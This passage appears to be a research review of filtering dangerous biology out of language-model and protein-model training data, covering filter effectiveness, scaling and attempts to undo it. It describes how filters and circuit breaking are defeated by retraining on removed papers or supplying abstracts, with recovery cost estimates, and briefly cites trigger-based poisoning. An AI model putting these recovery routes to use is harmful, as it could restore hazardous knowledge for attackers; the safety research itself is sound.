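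The team expressed the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 5% of the computation, which is a compute slowdown of 20 times (1/0.05). A negative penalty means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Articles tested | Penalty with the narrow filter | Penalty with the wide filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
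| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% |

Both filters removed every article labelled as biology, but the wide filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, made the model worse at biology than the narrow one did. The model must therefore have been learning some biology from those articles. Removing only the biology articles also made it slightly worse at the neighbouring subjects.

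Going from the narrow filter to the wide one reduced the equivalent computation for biology only slightly, from about 5% to about 4%, but increased the slowdown on the neighbouring subjects from about 1.1 times to 3 times. A developer would accept that trade-off only if the last remnants of a subject were very dangerous.

Common knowledge of disease would probably survive even the wide filter. Each article had only one label, so an article on a medieval city or a colonial war could describe an epidemic and still be labeled history. The filtered models trained on such articles slightly more often than the unfiltered model did, because the remaining articles took up the training time freed by removing science. Removing every medical article from Wikipedia might therefore have given a model more practice at predicting that people died of plague, while removing the explanation of why they died.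 Shilov and colleagues did not test this, and their loss figures do not show which facts a model learned.

The results also depend on Wikipedia having separate articles for separate subjects, whereas a typical web page may mix several. Rathi and Radford found that most documents contain at least a few medical words, which suggests that filtering whole documents would leave more of the targeted content behind on the open web than on Wikipedia.

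### Filters with poor labels

A developer who removes medical text has plenty of examples to work from. Good labels are harder to get for a narrow or secret subject, so Rathi and Radford tested what happens when a classifier is unreliable.

They began by randomly flipping some of their word classifier's labels, so that some medical words stayed in the text and some harmless ones were removed. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of words. Flipping a tenth of its labels raises that figure to about 19%, rather than 21%, because some flips correct earlier mistakes. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less and less once the filter was already bad.

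Testing with random errors is somewhat artificial, because a real classifier tends to repeat the same kind of mistake and could miss almost all the text on one part of the subject.

A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, stricter filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge. They suggest that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the harmless text, and that a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. However, stricter filtering makes models of any given size worse at everything.

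The labels can also be fairly crude. The team asked Claude to label whole sentences or documents as medical or not, then gave every word the label of the text it came from. A word classifier trained on these labels filtered only slightly less well than one trained on the detailed labels. In another test, they trained a stronger classifier on labels from a weaker one. The stronger classifier did better than the weaker one at classifying words, but worse at classifying whole documents.

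Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. So a developer can't easily remove a subject by filtering only the last, most scientific part of the training text.

### Whether larger models need stricter filters

All of these models are tiny compared with the ones people use, so it matters how the results change with size. Both kinds of filter in Rathi and Radford's study were more effective in larger models, because each increase in computation improved predictions of medical text less in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones.

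Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects, such as virology, and stayed small on the others. The researchers removed entire collections of specialist papers, so none of those papers could slip through, but ordinary web pages about viruses presumably stayed in the training text.

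Shilov and colleagues expect the opposite for real filters, which let some documents through. Larger models learn more from each document, so they could learn a dangerous skill from the few that remain. In the researchers' experiment with English and Spanish stories, filtering became much less effective once even a small share of the Spanish text got through. One per cent of that text was about seven million tokens, though, and models can learn a language from scattered examples more easily than they can learn a set of unrelated facts.

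To support their argument about size, they cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that nearly the same number of planted documents could teach models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to misbehave in response to a trigger, although the larger models were trained on 20 times as much clean text. Learning one repeated behaviour is very different from learning a field of science, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

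A finding by Gu, Lyu and colleagues supports the worry more directly. The threshold for learning facts falls as models get larger, following a power law, so a filter that leaves too little virology for a small model could leave enough for a large one.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly measuring different things. The compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered model trained with the same computation, but it doesn't measure how much the filtered model knows. Suppose a developer increases the computation used to train a filtered model from 1 unit to 100, and the slowdown rises from 10 to 30. By the usual measure, the filter has become three times as effective. But the old model knew as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 0.1 units, while the new one knows as much as an unfiltered model trained with about 3.3 units, or 33 times as much computation.

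In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest document-filtered model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and therefore better than their smallest unfiltered model. To keep a model's knowledge of a subject from growing, the slowdown caused by filtering would have to increase as fast as the computation used in training. What a model knows matters more for misuse than how far it lags behind an unfiltered one.

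Glarou and Jaggi's results also show that whether filtering affects larger models more depends on the measure. Their document filter raised the loss on medical exam answers by 1.24 to 1.39 across model sizes, with no clear trend. A constant gap in loss can still correspond to a growing slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last. The word filter's effect did increase with size, but part of the jump in the largest model probably came from removing 20% of the text instead of 15%.

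On the other hand, Rathi and Radford's results already reflect some missed text. Their classifiers made mistakes at every size, and the larger models were trained on more text, so more medical words must have got past the filter, yet the slowdown still grew. If missed documents eventually cancel a filter's effect, that happens in models larger than the ones they trained.

Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become more effective up to a certain model size and then less effective, as models become able to learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering. It adds that filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science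 or engineering, but not when it removes a niche topic. If so, developers may have to choose between a narrow filter that does too little and a broad one that also removes useful science. Researchers who filter viruses out of the training data for protein sequence models have to consider the same question about model size.

Good labels could also be harder to obtain for larger models. Rathi and Radford identified medical text using models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use, so it would have to rely on a weaker one, or on human experts, to recognise every passage from which the new model might learn the subject.

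## Giving the removed knowledge back through documents, search or further training

Filtering determines what a model knows when its training ends. After that, a user can paste a research paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also train it on the missing subject. Each of these can restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed.

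### Answering with the text in view

O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions to compare how well their models answered from memory and when given the relevant text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP makers' collection of sensitive biology papers. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They also told Claude to avoid making the right answer the longest, since that flaw had made answers on WMDP-Bio easy to guess.

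In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, and both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had kept specialised facts out of the models, but they could still find such facts in a technical text.

If the questions turned out as the team intended, doing well on this test takes little more than careful reading. Picking one of four answers with the right abstract on the page is much easier than reading a dozen papers that disagree and deciding which to trust. However, the team also asked Claude for questions that need deep understanding and solid background knowledge, which fits poorly with the aim of making them trivial. If many questions did need such knowledge, the filtered models' success is more worrying.

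A model needs some background knowledge to use a text. When a prompt contained medical words, Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat them but almost always used them wrongly. Those models were about a quarter the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and the filter was meant to remove all of medicine. A bioweapon filter leaves in most of the ordinary biology a model needs to understand a virology abstract.

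The same ability should let people restore harmless knowledge that a filter removes. A doctor whose filtered model has little information about an uncommon infection could give it a reference article on it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this only with sensitive papers, but an article on treating hepatitis B should be no harder for a model to use.

### When a person could read the same page

Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that unlearning is not enough to control what a model produces. As O'Brien and colleagues summarise it, a model doesn't need harmful information in its weights to provide it. If the model is capable enough, it can use information that someone gives it. The argument applies equally to filtering training data, and it matters more now that many models can search the web and find that information themselves.

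O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that an attacker who can connect a model to a search tool can also use that tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing when the attacker wants a single fact and knows where to look, but less so when most of the work is finding the right papers, understanding them and combining their findings, because a model might do much of that faster than a person.

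Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, has since changed his mind. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025 and had not thought far enough ahead. He explained that he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from the AI agents that run his experiments day and night. A capable assistant can still help someone who could do the task alone or look up how to do it.

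The comparison with programming is limited, though, because O'Brien's agents know programming very well, while a filtered model working on virology would have to learn the subject from the papers it was reading. His experience is a good reason to doubt the footnote, but we can't infer from it how much a model would help in a field that its developer had kept out of its training.

### Blocking the text as well as the memory

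Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, can keep a model from using hazardous information in documents it is given, which filtering fails to do. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models no longer answered the open-book questions well, even though the documents contained the answers. Filtering holds up much better than circuit breaking against retraining. Because each method covers the other's main weakness, the team recommends using both.

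However, an attacker can combine these methods. The team retrained its models on sensitive papers and gave them the abstracts during the test. No defence held, not even filtering combined with circuit breaking. Retraining probably disables the circuit breaking, so the model can read hazardous text like any other and get the facts it lacks from the abstract.

Circuit breaking also prevents legitimate users from filling gaps in the model's knowledge by supplying a paper, which they could do with filtering alone.

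### Training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on all 24,453 sensitive papers to test how long the effect of filtering lasts under further training. Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps and used about 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the number used in the original training. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

This was a demanding test in one respect, because the collection includes papers that the WMDP makers used to write their questions. A real attacker would seldom have training material that matched the desired knowledge so closely. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a different attack might recover more than theirs did.

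Earlier safeguards were much easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues list ten previous studies that tried to restore sensitive biology knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest attack in any of them lasted 3,000 steps, and in four of them the longest was 20 steps or fewer. They conclude that several hundred steps, often far fewer, had been enough to defeat the existing methods. To explain this, they quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" of changed behaviour over abilities that remain intact. An attacker only has to remove that wrapper, which takes less training than teaching a filtered model the subject.

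The team also retrained its models for the same length of time on Wikipedia articles that were not chosen for any connection with sensitive biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A hospital or company that adapts a filtered open-weight model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to bring back the dangerous knowledge by accident.

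Two other teams retrained their models until loss on the missing subject fell to the unfiltered model's level, and counted the tokens this took. Rathi and Radford retrained their medical models on medical papers, and Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on biology. For comparison, both teams did the same with models that had learned the subject and then gone through RMU, the unlearning method from the makers of WMDP-Bio.

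| Subject removed and model size | Method | Tokens needed to catch up, compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Document filter | 1.5 times as many |
| Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Medical words readable but not predicted | 3 times |
| Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Medical words replaced | 13 times |
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Narrow document filter | 6.5 times |
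| Biology, 254 million parameters | Wide document filter | 7 times |
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Selective Gradient Masking | 7 times |

In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of further training to regain the removed knowledge, and the model with the narrow filter needed 85 million. The wide filter, which also removed three neighbouring subjects, raised the narrow filter's figure by only about 8%, to 92 million.

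Rathi and Radford's document filter, the closest of their three methods to a bioweapon filter, did surprisingly badly, lasting only one and a half times as long as unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as durable as the methods they compared it with. One reason for the difference may be that most of the documents Rathi and Radford kept still contained some medical words, which gave their model a head start. Document filtering lasted longer in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, possibly because they used Wikipedia, which divides its subjects more neatly.

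Rathi and Radford's larger models, both filtered and unlearned, needed less retraining relative to their original training, and the amount needed fell fastest with size for the unlearned models. The unlearned model's loss also dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began, as one would expect if the knowledge was still there. The filtered models improved more gradually.

These results seem to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their models had not caught up after 305 million tokens. This may be partly because a model's loss on medical papers can fall before it has learned the facts in them, and O'Brien and colleagues' test questions require those facts. Their models saw each paper only a couple of times during retraining, and the research on repetition suggests that this is too few for most models to reliably remember a fact that appears in a single paper.

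### Whether $100 would undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, draw a much less encouraging conclusion from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. They estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as the amount of retraining needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the amount their models resisted.

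The estimate starts from the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues report, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four retraining runs:

- Total computing time: 17 × 2 = 34 chip-hours
- Average for one run: 34 / 4 = 8.5 chip-hours, which they round up to 10 for the more demanding kind of run
- Cost at $5 per chip-hour: 10 × $5 = $50

The original wording is ambiguous, and the 17 hours could instead refer to each run, which would raise the cost to $170. But a separate calculation supports the lower figure. O'Brien and colleagues' formula gives about 1.74 × 10¹⁹ operations for training a model of 6.86 billion parameters on 305 million tokens (8.32 × 6.86 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸). Their chips performed about 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during pretraining, so one chip would need 8.7 hours at that speed.

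Fifty dollars is about right for one run, but the run did not reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps with their filtered models still behind the unfiltered one, so the figure supports their reading. Nobody has measured what full recovery would cost in these models. In the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained themselves, fine-tuning did restore the lost performance, for under $80.

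Their broader point still holds after the correction, because full recovery would cost only about $500 in computing time even if it took ten times as much retraining. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more for little extra money. Computing cost alone would deter few people who had the necessary skills and data.

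Data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good retraining data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers they used. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the attacker has a suitable dataset, but acknowledge that one may not always be available. They add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

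It is hard to tell how large this obstacle is, however. Because the WMDP collection consists of published papers, much of the cost of building a similar one would come from choosing the right papers. A large part of the $200,000 also presumably paid for writing and checking test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

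Filtering also creates a security problem. A developer who separates sensitive documents from hundreds of millions of others ends up with a collection that an attacker would want for retraining. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Other developers who filter would need to protect or delete the documents they remove, since a leak could save an attacker much of the work of gathering data.

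### Why it matters who runs the model

O'Brien now warns that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them or supply the missing information in the prompt. He worries that his paper was too optimistic and that companies may treat filtering as a complete solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not keep working as models become more capable.

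O'Brien's warning rests mostly on evidence already in the original paper, which reported that filtered models could use supplied text and that the combined attack defeated every defence. But the paper mainly emphasised that filtering made models far harder to tamper with, and O'Brien now thinks it should have emphasised the ways around the filter more. He argues that a lasting safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the dangerous knowledge later and from reasoning about it when it is supplied in a prompt. Nobody yet knows how to build such a safeguard, and he wants developers to invest in the research.

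If a company keeps a model on its own servers, users cannot carry out the combined attack unless the company lets them retrain the model. They can still paste in documents or ask the model to search, but the company can inspect the text and the model's answer, and block either.

Filtering might make that inspection easier. Rathi and Radford suggest that an advanced model without knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length before answering. If it does this in writing, the company's screening programs have more text from which to detect a dangerous request. An unfiltered model could give the same answer from memory in a sentence. Rathi and Radford did not test this prediction about future models.

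A serious objection to filtering the training data of models that stay on a company's servers is that other controls could make it unnecessary. To stop such a model from using dangerous text it finds online, the company needs reliable monitoring or a model trained not to misuse the text. If it has either, it could apply the same control to what the model already knows.

The objection is weaker if those controls sometimes fail, and O'Brien and colleagues expect screening programs to block most attacks but not all. If a harmful question gets past screening, an unfiltered model may answer it correctly from memory, while a filtered model is more likely to be wrong unless the attacker has also supplied the right text. Filtering is a second line of defence, and its value depends on how often screening fails and how easily attackers can find the text.

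A company could also test its own model by retraining it. When a model gives wrong answers about dangerous biology, it may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be suppressing it. If extensive retraining fails to bring the knowledge out, that is strong evidence that the model never had it. O'Brien and colleagues think this could help a company show that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm, which is a firmer basis for the claim than the model's refusals.

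The developer might want to give trusted users the full knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest doing this by training the filtered model on the removed material afterwards. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker, largely because the developer has the removed documents and plenty of computing power. If both the filtered model and those documents leaked, an attacker could train the model in the same way.

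## Filtering viruses out of protein and genome models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of prose, and their developers have also filtered the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. A genome is a much longer string of the four DNA letters.

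A protein language model usually learns by filling in gaps. Training hides about 15% of the letters (amino acids) in each protein and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives the hidden letters a higher probability. Many genome models instead predict the next letter, as chatbots do with tokens. Loss measures the prediction error in both cases. A protein model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0.

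The model learns which changes a protein can tolerate, because changes that break a protein seldom survive in nature. Researchers use such models to design medicines and to judge whether a patient's mutation is harmful. But a model trained only on sequences can't produce text, so it can't state that smallpox is deadly. Experiments on these models can therefore show what filtering does to specialised knowledge, but not whether common knowledge of disease survives it.

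Protein and genome models give a cleaner test of that, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. Chen and colleagues had to train a classifier to find harmful text, while a developer can find viral proteins by looking up their labels. The labels need only small corrections. Maiwald and colleagues added nine entries by hand because names on official lists of dangerous pathogens did not match the database. They also removed one false match and added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

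### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

ESM3-open is the downloadable version of a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. The company removed data on viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers' tests showed that the exclusions made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

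Evo 2 is a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

The filtered model predicted the excluded genomes poorly. The probabilities it gave to mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in experiments. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random. But Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get around the exclusion.

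These results are what one would expect if the filter worked, but the team had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Some of Evo 2's weakness on viruses might have been there without the filter, because models tend to do poorly on viruses even when nothing is filtered out. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that the ESM family of protein models represents viral proteins less well than proteins from cells.

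The same gap makes attempts to undo the filtering hard to interpret. Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that further training on excluded viral genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. The AI company Scale, which studied Evo 2 with several research groups, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers despite the filtering.

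Developers of newer models may rely more on other controls. EvolutionaryScale's team has since joined Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026). Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, the download page for its largest new protein language model, describes risk tests before release and does not mention leaving out viruses from the training data, though it refers readers to a separate paper for details of the tests. Biohub's website blocks keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, but those blocks don't apply to someone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

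Leaving viruses out also makes models less useful for public health. Biohub's *ESM3* describes an earlier project that trained an ESM model further on the spike proteins of the COVID-19 virus, to detect variants that might spread or cause more harm. The model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

### A comparison with unfiltered models

Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations, published the missing comparison in October 2026. They trained 23 protein models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, an older model in the ESM family. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens, with one token per amino acid. The full collection had about 49.5 million proteins. Each of the four filters removed everything the narrower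 ones did.

| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The relatives are proteins from cells that closely resemble a viral protein, and they outnumber the viral proteins by more than four to one. A filter that removes only proteins labeled "virus" would leave them in, so they are comparable to the ordinary biology that overlaps with sensitive virology in text.

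The team tested the models in three ways. One test measured the loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that the models had not seen. Another used published experiments in which scientists altered a protein in many ways and measured how well each version worked. The team ranked the same versions by the probability the model assigned to them, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. This test covered 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

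When a protein folds, amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. The remaining test measured how well a simple program could predict these contacts from the model's internal activity.

The table shows how removing all viral proteins, but not their relatives, changed the results on viral proteins. Higher loss and lower correlation mean worse results.

| Parameters | Change in loss | Change in rank correlation for mutations |
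|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

The filter hardly affected the smallest models, which learned little about viruses even without it. Its effect on loss grew with every increase in model size. In the mutation test, only the two largest models showed drops clearly greater than chance. Contact prediction for viral proteins also fell, by 1.6 percentage points in the 150-million-parameter model and 2.8 points in the largest.

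An increase of 0.173 in loss means the largest model was about as uncertain as if it had 19% more amino acids to choose from. Removing the relatives as well brought the increase to about 0.26, equivalent to 30% more amino acids. These effects are moderate, and the filtered models still predicted viral proteins far better than random guessing.

Filtering barely changed results on non-viral proteins. Loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models' loss at every size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models. The likely reason is that viruses made up less than 1% of the collection and the models learned little from them about anything else. By comparison, text filters that removed all of medicine also made models worse at biology.

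The widest filter removed 1.9 million non-viral proteins and also seemed to do no harm, but an average over random proteins could hide some damage. The removed relatives make up about 4% of all non-viral proteins, so the average would hardly have changed even if the model had become noticeably worse at them. A medical researcher who works on one of those proteins might still notice a difference.

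A narrow filter had most of the effect of the widest one. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing only human-infecting viruses raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins and raised the loss by 0.161. However, the extra benefit of wider filters grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford also found for strict text filters.

### What other proteins teach a model about viruses

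The filtered models still got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, although they had never trained on a protein labelled as viral. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the rank correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196. With all viral proteins removed, it rose by 0.071:

0.071 / 0.196 = 36%

The filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much.

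This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can learn part of a removed subject from the remaining data. Here it can do so because viral proteins consist of the same amino acids as all others and fold according to the same physics. A model can learn from millions of bacterial and animal proteins which changes would stop a protein from folding, then apply this to a virus.

Consistent with this explanation, at the two largest model sizes filtering harmed predictions of how well a virus or its protein functions more than predictions of whether the protein stays stable. Stability depends mostly on general rules of folding, while function depends more on what the particular virus does. The comparison is tentative because only six of the viral experiments measured stability.

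Some of the 36% may have come from the close relatives, which this filter left in. In the biggest model, removing them too made the increase in loss on viral proteins, compared with the unfiltered model, about 50% larger. A developer who wanted to prevent this kind of learning would have to remove related material as well, much as the wide filter in the Wikipedia experiment removed medicine and chemistry to remove the remaining biology.

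Further training on harmless data can also restore part of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues took the largest model trained without viruses or their relatives and trained it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. On a set of viral experiments kept aside for testing, its rank correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral experiments, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

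The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and remained well ahead. The extra training probably helped both models make better use of what they had already learned about proteins. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery when they retrained their filtered language models on Wikipedia articles, but that retraining did not teach anything close to the skill being tested.

### An uneven effect

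Filtering affected some virus families much more than others. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss in the largest model trained without viral proteins. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions of mutations had become worse. The rank correlation fell by an average of 0.342 in the six retrovirus experiments. In the other 25 viral experiments, the average drop works out to about 0.07.

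Filtering had almost no effect on how well the models predicted some virus families. The filtered model could have learned about these families from other proteins, or even the unfiltered model could have known too little about them for filtering to make much difference. Maiwald and colleagues found support for the second explanation, since filtering tended to hurt the two largest models most on the families that their unfiltered versions predicted best. The largest unfiltered model predicted retroviruses best, with a loss of 1.05, compared with 1.64 on the next-best family.

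The same problem affects the pathogens that worry governments most. Filtering raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss about a fifth as much for viruses on official control lists as for other human-infecting viruses. It is hard to show a filter's effect on proteins that the unfiltered model already predicts badly, and ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models. Filtering might have a larger effect on a newer model.

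When the team removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. Maiwald and colleagues consider this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on selected pathogens, such as the one in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, because researchers working on other viruses would lose little. The result also suggests that learning about one virus family does not readily make a model good at another.

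### Recovery for $80 or less

Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The team retrained the models on at most 1.31 billion tokens, about 0.4% as many as in the original training. The table gives the cost of the computation needed, at the team's price of $4 per hour on an Nvidia H100 chip. The costs listed for loss are for unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Performance on some other groups cost less to restore.

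| Parameters | Cost to recover the loss | Cost to recover predictions of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The costs are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals during retraining. They include only computing time, but the sequences needed for retraining are mostly public. The retrained models did slightly worse on non-viral proteins, and their results in a few experiments stayed below the unfiltered model's, but on average retraining removed the filter's effect.

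The low cost helps legitimate users. A laboratory that needs a model of viral proteins for vaccine research could restore the missing ability itself, at a price most laboratories could easily afford.

Larger models took more computation to recover, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this might become an obstacle for much larger models. Part of the increase occurs because larger models use more computation to process each token. Maiwald and colleagues also report that larger models needed more tokens to recover, as a share of the number they were originally trained on, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank with size in their medical models. Maiwald and colleagues explain their result by noting that larger models improved faster during retraining but started with a larger gap to close.

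The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount. Suppose a model with four times as many parameters needs twice as many tokens to recover. In Rathi and Radford's design, it was originally trained on four times as many tokens, so the tokens needed for recovery fall by half as a share of original training. That share doubles in Maiwald and colleagues' design, because the amount of original training doesn't change.

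The protein results are also less clear at the largest sizes. The 650-million-parameter model needed between 0.92 and 1.05 billion tokens to recover the loss, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 0.79 and 1.31 billion. These ranges overlap, so the larger model may not have needed more tokens, though it did seem to need more on the mutation test. Each model was trained only once, which makes differences between sizes less certain.

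### Comparing the results with language models

For both kinds of model, larger filtered models still did better on the removed subject than smaller ones, but the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size widened as the models grew.

The evidence on retraining is also more consistent than the teams' conclusions suggest. O'Brien and colleagues call their filter tamper-resistant because their models had not caught up after about 300 million tokens, while Maiwald and colleagues call theirs "not durable". Yet the largest protein model's loss had not recovered after more than twice as many tokens, although its predictions of mutations recovered after roughly 260 to 390 million. The comparison is rough because an amino acid is not equivalent to a piece of a word. But much of the disagreement is about whether a filter counts as protection if undoing it takes only a modest computing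 bill, and Maiwald and colleagues raise that objection to the language-model result too.

The 36% figure is harder to apply to language models. A protein model can learn something about every virus from the general rules of protein folding, and ordinary biology may similarly help a language model answer some virology questions. But much of expert virology consists of arbitrary details, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed little sign of having inferred them.

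Text also contains more repetition than this protein collection. Maiwald and colleagues trained on a version of the database that keeps one representative of each group of similar proteins, so there were few near-copies for the filter to miss. Their nearly exact filter therefore shows how well filtering can work with good labels, and a text filter that uses ordinary classifiers will probably remove its subject less completely.

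Good labels also make retraining easier. Anyone can use the public database to collect the viral proteins that a developer removed, whereas someone retraining a language model would first have to find and select the right documents. Recovering removed knowledge may therefore take more effort in language models than the results from protein models suggest.

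## Whether a model's ignorance lowers the risk of a biological attack

Developers filter training data to make biological attacks less likely. Filtering lowers a model's scores on tests of specialised biology, but this reduces the risk only if the missing knowledge would have helped an attacker. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory trial in which beginners worked with or without AI models, but it didn't compare filtered models with unfiltered ones.

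### What the missing knowledge is worth

Knowing that a pathogen is deadly barely helps an attacker. Anyone who wants to start an epidemic already knows that epidemics kill, and can look up the deadliest pathogens in an encyclopedia. Removing this knowledge from a model would hardly hinder an attacker and would make the model less useful to everyone else, so a developer has no security reason to remove it.

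Expert guidance is more useful to an attacker than facts about pathogens. Someone with a basic scientific education may not know which papers matter or why an experiment failed, and a model, unlike a paper, can answer follow-up questions. Even with good advice, though, a person has to learn practical skills in the lab.

A simple formula shows what a filter could achieve. If N people attempt an attack, the expected number of successful attacks it prevents is

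N × (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ is each person's chance of success with an unfiltered model and p₂ the chance with a filtered one. The difference shrinks if the attacker can find the same information online, and it disappears if the attacker can simply switch to an equally capable unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. A company that filters a closed model may therefore gain about that much time, unless the developers of open-weight models filter theirs too.

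### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

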